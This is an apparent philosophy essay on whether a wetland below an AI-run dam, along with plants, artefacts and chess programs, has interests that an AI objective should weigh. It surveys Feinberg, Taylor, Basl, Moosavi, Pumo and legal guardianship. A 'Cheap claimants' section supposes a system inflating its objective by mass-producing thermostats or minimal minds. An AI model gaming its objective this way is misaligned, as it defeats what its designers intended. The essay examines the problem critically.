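Language models at least answer questions, though researchers disagree about what the answers show. The wetland below the dam cannot answer questions or make choices. If the AI system holds back too much water, the reeds will die and the mud will dry out, and many people would say that this harms the wetland itself and not just the people who enjoy it. The wetland has a claim of its own only if it has interests and those interests must count in decisions. Philosophers disagree about both conditions.

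### Interests made of wants

Joel Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that only beings with interests can have rights, because a right-holder must be able to benefit and others must be able to act on its behalf. A thing without interests has no "behalf" or "sake". Feinberg thought that interests are made up of desires and aims, which require something like belief, because a creature that wants one thing in order to get another must at least expect the first to lead to the second.

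A cat passes this test. If someone leaves money for a cat's care, the trustee looks after the cat's interests. A custodian of the Taj Mahal protects the building for people who value it. Feinberg's other example of a "mere thing" was a beautiful natural wilderness, so he would have classed the wetland with the Taj Mahal. People may have a duty to look after it, but they don't owe that duty to the wetland. He also thought that a species, unlike an individual elephant, cannot have interests, and that our duties to preserve it are duties to future people.

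Feinberg thought a being could be harmed without feeling the harm. If someone spreads lies about you in a distant town, he thought, they injure you even if you never find out, because you want a good reputation and not just the feeling of having one. Sentientists are stricter. Peter Singer, for example, holds that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests at all. According to Delon's *Agential value*, sentientists reason that moral status protects a being's welfare, that welfare requires a point of view from which things go well or badly, and that only beings with experiences have a point of view.

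### Agency without experience

Nicolas Delon himself rejects the last step. He argues that agency is also enough for welfare, because events can be good for an agent by promoting its aims or by involving it in activities such as planning, exploring and playing. Some robots and AI systems could then have moral status without feeling anything. He cites the philosopher David Chalmers's "Vulcans", imaginary beings that think, plan and have projects but feel no emotions. It would seem wrong to kill or imprison them. But Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious, so the example shows at most that a conscious being can matter without emotions.

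Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, also emphasizes desires over sentience. He expects vast numbers of AI systems to have preferences about how the world should be, and he thinks we should object to forcing them to work against their will even if we are still confused about consciousness.

A defender of this view can start from how we treat people. Suppose a patient wants the truth about his illness, although he would be happier not knowing. If his doctor tells him because he wants to know, she gives weight to his preference rather than his feelings. A sentientist can reply that his preference counts only because he is also conscious. But the sentientist then has to explain what consciousness adds here, since getting what he wants makes the patient feel worse.

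*A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, an openly speculative essay by Pumo, treats agency as the basic value. Having more choices is good for an agent, and suffering is bad partly because it takes choices away. Pumo holds that every part of reality has some agency, and values biodiversity because it increases the number of states the whole system could reach. This would give people a reason to preserve the wetland, but it would not give the wetland a claim of its own. Delon's view supports such a claim even less, because he assumes that being alive is not enough for welfare and that only individuals have welfare.

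### How a plant can be worse off

The best argument for going further is the case of a willow at the edge of the wetland. Suppose everybody has left the valley, and a rusty drum leaks acid onto the willow's roots and kills it. The acid seems to have been bad for the willow, although the willow wanted nothing and nobody else wanted anything for it. If that is literally true, things can go better or worse for a being that has no preferences. Idealised preferences don't help explain this either, because a willow has no aims for an idealising procedure to start from.

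The philosopher Paul Taylor set out a "life-centered" ethics in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981) and developed it in his book *Respect for Nature* (1986, reissued 2011). The book defends the inherent worth of all living things without claiming that plants have moral rights. Taylor saw each organism as a centre of activity with a good of its own, which it pursues in its own way. A willow's roots take up water and its bark keeps out infection, so we can say what helps or hinders it without mentioning our own interests. One critic complained that the theory makes killing a wildflower as bad as killing a person, a charge Taylor rejected in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983). A willow can have an interest that counts for less than an infant's.

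Feinberg thought that ordinary language misleads us here. We say some paints are good for walls, but walls have no welfare. A car needs oil to run, but running out is no tragedy for the car. He also described a gardener who pinches off a bush's dead flowers before they form seeds, so that the bush will flower again. We say the bush is flourishing, even though the gardener has frustrated its tendency to produce seeds. Feinberg concluded that what flourishes is our interest in the bush.

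Taylor's supporters can use the example of the gardener too. To say that she frustrates the bush's tendency, we have to know what that tendency is, and we don't learn that from what she wants. A wall has no comparable tendency for a painter to frustrate. But this doesn't show that the gardener harms the bush, because a tendency may just be something a thing does.

Feinberg's list of what mere things lack includes latent tendencies, a direction of growth and natural fulfilments, all of which trees have. He admitted that trees are not mere things like rocks, but he added that interests require beliefs, which rules out trees having interests. Taylor's supporters dispute this requirement.

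### If plants have interests, machines may have them too

Anyone who claims that the willow has interests needs to explain why taking up water is a goal of its roots and not just an effect of having them. Many philosophers appeal to natural selection. Willows have roots that take up water because such roots helped their ancestors survive. In John Basl's version of this account, which Moosavi sets out in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, an organism has a goal if selection among its ancestors favoured that goal, and whatever promotes the goal is good for the organism. Water is therefore good for the willow and acid is bad for it, whatever anyone wants.

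If a history of selection is enough to give the willow a good of its own, it seems to give a wheelbarrow one too, because people also select things. A wheelbarrow has two handles because builders found that two handles let one person push it. Rust would then be bad for the wheelbarrow itself. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl calls it a central dogma of environmental ethics that organisms have interests that deserve moral consideration and artefacts do not. Synthetic organisms make this harder to believe because they are both organisms and artefacts. In *The good of non-sentient entities*, Basl and Sandler conclude that plants, synthetic organisms and ordinary artefacts all have a good of their own.

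Many philosophers find it absurd that artefacts could have interests, and reject the argument that leads to this conclusion. Basl accepts the conclusion but denies that such interests matter morally. He imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining artefacts, and thinks she has no obligation to spare them. He thinks the interests of plants don't matter morally either, so he rejects Taylor's view that all living things deserve moral consideration. Moosavi objects that our intuition about the last woman fits just as well with the view that artefacts have no interests.

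Relying on selection also has an odd result for plants. Suppose loose matter happened to form a flower identical to an ordinary marsh marigold. It would have no ancestors, so selection could not have given it any ends. Acid would then be bad for the ordinary marigold but not for the copy. Basl and Sandler accept this because they see no better way to explain how anything can be good for a plant.

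### Attempts to exclude the machines

Gary Varner tried to separate plants from machines by their origins. On his view, natural selection gives organisms their functions, while the functions of machines come from designers' intentions. Moosavi finds no explanation of why this difference should affect whether something has interests. Varner's view would also mean that an organism designed in a laboratory had no interests, even if it fed and repaired itself like any other. Some clay crystals can meet the conditions for natural selection, yet nobody thinks that things go well or badly for them.

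Taylor answered that a machine's goals are derivative, while a living thing's are original. *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, a set of university course notes, gives the example of a car's "need" for oil, which is really its owner's need. Basl and Sandler reply that an entity's goal can come from someone else and still be its own. Farmers bred sheep for their own purposes, but breaking a sheep's legs is still bad for the sheep. Parents may steer their daughter towards music, but her wish to be a musician can still be her own.

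Moosavi thinks Taylor was right, but that what matters is who benefits from a function rather than where it came from. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, and we call pumping its function because the animal benefits from it. A car carries people and makes noise, and we call carrying people its function because we find it useful. If people had never existed, nothing would make carrying the car's function and noise a side effect. A willow's roots would still have a function, and since nobody outside the tree needs to benefit from it, the willow itself must benefit. A sheep bred for its wool has both kinds of function, because its wool serves us and its heart serves the sheep.

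Moosavi's argument is the most promising of these replies. It also explains why a heart has no interests of its own, although selection shaped it as much as it shaped the animal. But the argument works only for people who already accept that calling something a function implies that something benefits, and Moosavi acknowledges that this account of functions is controversial. A sentientist can accept everything biologists say about roots and still hold that they merely cause the tree to survive. The argument therefore shows how someone could consistently include plants and exclude machines, but it doesn't show that anyone must include plants.

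### A chess program that is losing

A chess program is a useful test case because its utility function is so clear. It might score a position +3 if it is about a knight ahead and −3 if it is a knight behind, and it picks the move that leads to the best score it can find. Pumo asks whether repeatedly beating such a program would be morally equivalent to torture.

A negative score doesn't show that a game-playing program is faring badly, because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. If a programmer added 100 to every score, the program would play the same moves, but hardly any position would have a negative score. A ranking alone never shows where a bad life begins. For people, we can tell from how they feel, or from whether they would rather not go on as they are.

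It is also unclear what would be good for the program. It could be winning, high scores, or accurate scores. A fault that scored every position +9 would produce high scores but make the program play terribly.

Pumo answers that playing against the program is fine because it is a tool. It adds to what a larger agent can do and has little potential to act on its own, so the best anyone can do for it is to use it and perhaps preserve it. That is a sensible way to treat a chess program, but if treating something well always coincides with using it for our own purposes, we may as well say that it has no good of its own.

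The table shows which things would have interests on each view, assuming that willows feel nothing.

| View | Otter | Willow | Chess program | The wetland as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg | Yes | No | Only with beliefs and desires | No |
| Sentientists | Yes | No | Only with experiences | No |
| Delon | Yes | No | Only if it is an agent | No |
| Taylor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Basl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if selection shaped it as a whole |

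### What someone would have to decide about the wetland

Even Taylor, who counts the interests of every reed and mussel, gives the wetland no interests beyond theirs. According to the course notes, he thought the good of an ecosystem reduces to the total or average good of the organisms in it. The total and the average can favour different schedules. If 500 crowded willows each reach half of full health, their total is 250 and their average is 0.5. If a flood leaves 200 willows at 90 per cent of full health, the total falls to 180 and the average rises to 0.9.

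Sustaining itself does not show that the wetland can benefit, even if it does so much as an organism does. Reeds slow the water, silt settles out of it, and more reeds take root in the silt, but many things sustain themselves without benefiting. Moosavi describes a stick that floats down a river and gets stuck against a rock. The stick creates a backwash that holds it in place, but nobody thinks that staying there is good for the stick. A panic disorder also sustains itself, but a doctor who cures it does not wrong it. Each attack makes the person more alert to signs of the next one and more likely to avoid places where she might learn that she is safe.

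If the engineer includes the wetland anyway, she first has to decide where it ends. The edge of the reeds moves with the seasons, the otters hunt far upstream, and groundwater from the farmer's fields feeds the pools. Pumo points out that even a human mind has no sharp boundary, since it depends on the rest of the body and on its surroundings. This rarely causes trouble, because a person can speak for herself as a whole.

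The engineer also has to decide how many claimants the wetland counts as. Suppose she gives it the same scores as the mussels in the earlier example, with the spring flood best, and a tenth of anyone else's weight. In the same wet year, the even release still ranks first. If two roads cross the wetland and she counts it as three wetlands, their combined weight is 0.3, which is above the 0.22 needed to switch the choice to the spring flood. Raising the weight of a single wetland from 0.1 to 0.3 has the same effect. Basl would set the weight at zero, and nothing about the wetland's condition shows what the weight should be.

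Those scores assume that the spring flood is best for the wetland, and she would have to decide that too. Suppose the operator has used the irrigation schedule for years, and ecologists predict the following.

| Measure | Irrigation | Even release | Spring flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant matter, in tonnes per hectare | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Number of plant species | 30 | 25 | 60 |
| Share of the vegetation that stays as it is now | 95% | 60% | 40% |

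Steady water produces a thick bed of reeds, while a flood clears space for other plants, and each measure favours a different water schedule. More careful fieldwork would improve the predictions for all three measures, but it would not show which one tracks what is good for the wetland. In the infants' case, the engineer can at least start from the fact that illness is bad for them.

### Cheap claimants

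An objective that adds up the good of everything with a function also gives a system a reason to create more such things. Suppose Basl is right that thermostats have a good of their own, and an engineer, against his advice, counts a working thermostat as a thousandth of a healthy infant. Ten thousand thermostats would then count as much as ten infants and need much less care. Pumo considers a larger version, in which someone fills the universe with trillions of tiny programs that receive their rewards instantly.

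Pumo responds that agency doesn't add up in this way. If the cells of a human body were separated and each kept alive in its own box, with every choice a cell can handle, no number of these cells would have the options open to one person. Pumo also gives each copy of an agent less weight when the agent is easy to copy, so the ten-thousandth thermostat would add almost nothing.

This removes the reason to build the warehouse, but if only exact copies counted for less, a system could make each thermostat slightly different, so somebody would have to decide which differences matter. Pumo also holds that, all else equal, rescuers should save the more intelligent of two beings because that being opens up more possibilities for everyone, a rule most people would reject in a hospital.

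An engineer could instead give each kind of claimant a fixed share of the total, so that new thermostats would take weight only from other thermostats. She would then have to decide which kinds there are and how large a share each should get. Counting only claimants that have experiences would exclude the thermostats, but a system could still mass-produce minds that feel mild pleasure, using few resources.

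### Protecting the wetland through people's concern

People can protect the wetland without deciding that it has interests. The easiest way is to count the preferences of those who care about it. Feinberg interpreted laws that "protect" redwoods as protecting people's interests in the trees. A learner would have plenty of evidence of these preferences, such as visits, donations and votes. The conservationist's wish for more otters would already be in the objective.

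As with Russell's approach to animals, this protection lasts only as long as people care, so an ugly marsh that nobody visits would get very little. It can also misrepresent the people who do care. Feinberg discussed the theory that laws against cruelty to animals exist to spare the feelings of animal lovers. He replied that animal lovers themselves would say the protection belongs to the animals, and that their feelings would be hard to explain if they didn't believe this. Many people who love the wetland likewise believe that its protection belongs to the wetland. Feinberg would say they are mistaken, but using an objective that counts only their preferences assumes he is right without arguing for it.

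### Appointing a guardian

Another way is to let someone speak for the wetland. In *Animal Liberation & Env Ethics*, Sagoff mentions Christopher Stone's suggestion that the law should give even trees legal standing, so that somebody could represent their interests in court.

New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017 recognises the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, as an indivisible and living whole, and makes it a legal person. Two people act and speak on its behalf, one nominated by the government and one by the iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river. The Act also sets out values to guide decisions, including the idea that the river sustains the life in it and the communities along it.

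The statute defines the river's boundaries and how many claimants it counts as. Its list of values gives the guardians some idea of what would be better for the river. The statute does not set a numerical weight for the river's interests against a town's drinking water or a farmer's crop, and it leaves existing private property rights in place unless it expressly says otherwise. The guardians still have to argue for the river case by case.

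Feinberg thought that someone who cannot give instructions can still be represented. Courts appoint lawyers for small children, and a trustee can act for a cat. But he thought nobody could represent a thing without interests, so he would have regarded the river's guardians as custodians or as representatives of the people who value it. The river's legal personhood does not show that it has interests of its own, because a company is also a legal person, and Feinberg explained its interests as those of its members.

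If the AI system at the dam took a guardian's statements as evidence, it would learn what she wants for the wetland. When an infant's guardian makes a mistake, the infant may fall ill, and others can see that the guardian was wrong. But if one guardian of the wetland wants reeds and another wants open water, nothing that happens in the wetland will show which is right. The system would have to rely on how the guardians were chosen and on the standards they had agreed to follow.

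### Limiting interference

A system could also protect the wetland by leaving it alone, which avoids having to score its condition. Andrew Critch, a researcher who works on AI safety, developed the idea of boundaries in a series of posts in 2022. By a boundary he means an approximate causal separation between one region of the world and another, such as a cell membrane or the fence around a garden. In his formal version, a living system has an inside, an outside and a boundary between them. If the boundary is perfect, the outside affects the inside only by way of the boundary. One can measure how far a real boundary falls short of this, in simplified form, as

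leak = I(inside next; outside now | inside now, boundary now)

A boundary's leak is the information that the present state of the outside gives about the next state of the inside, beyond what the inside and the boundary already reveal. A perfect boundary has a leak of zero bits. A rule against interference would forbid an AI system from forcing its way past such boundaries, whatever is inside them.

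A rule against forcing a way through boundaries suits a cell or a person better than a wetland, which has no membrane. Rain, birds and groundwater enter a wetland from every direction. The dam damages it without breaching any boundary, by changing how much water arrives at its edge. A system controlling the dam could therefore dry out the wetland and still comply with the rule. A stricter rule could forbid the system to change what arrives, but an engineer would need a normal flow for comparison, and the flow before the dam was built would differ from last year's. Neither rule would require the system to release water in a natural drought, when the wetland most needs it.

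One advantage of limits on interference over scores is that they give a system no reason to create more claimants. Building ten thousand thermostats would not help it comply. But other people could still exploit the limits, for instance by putting something protected in the river just below the dam.
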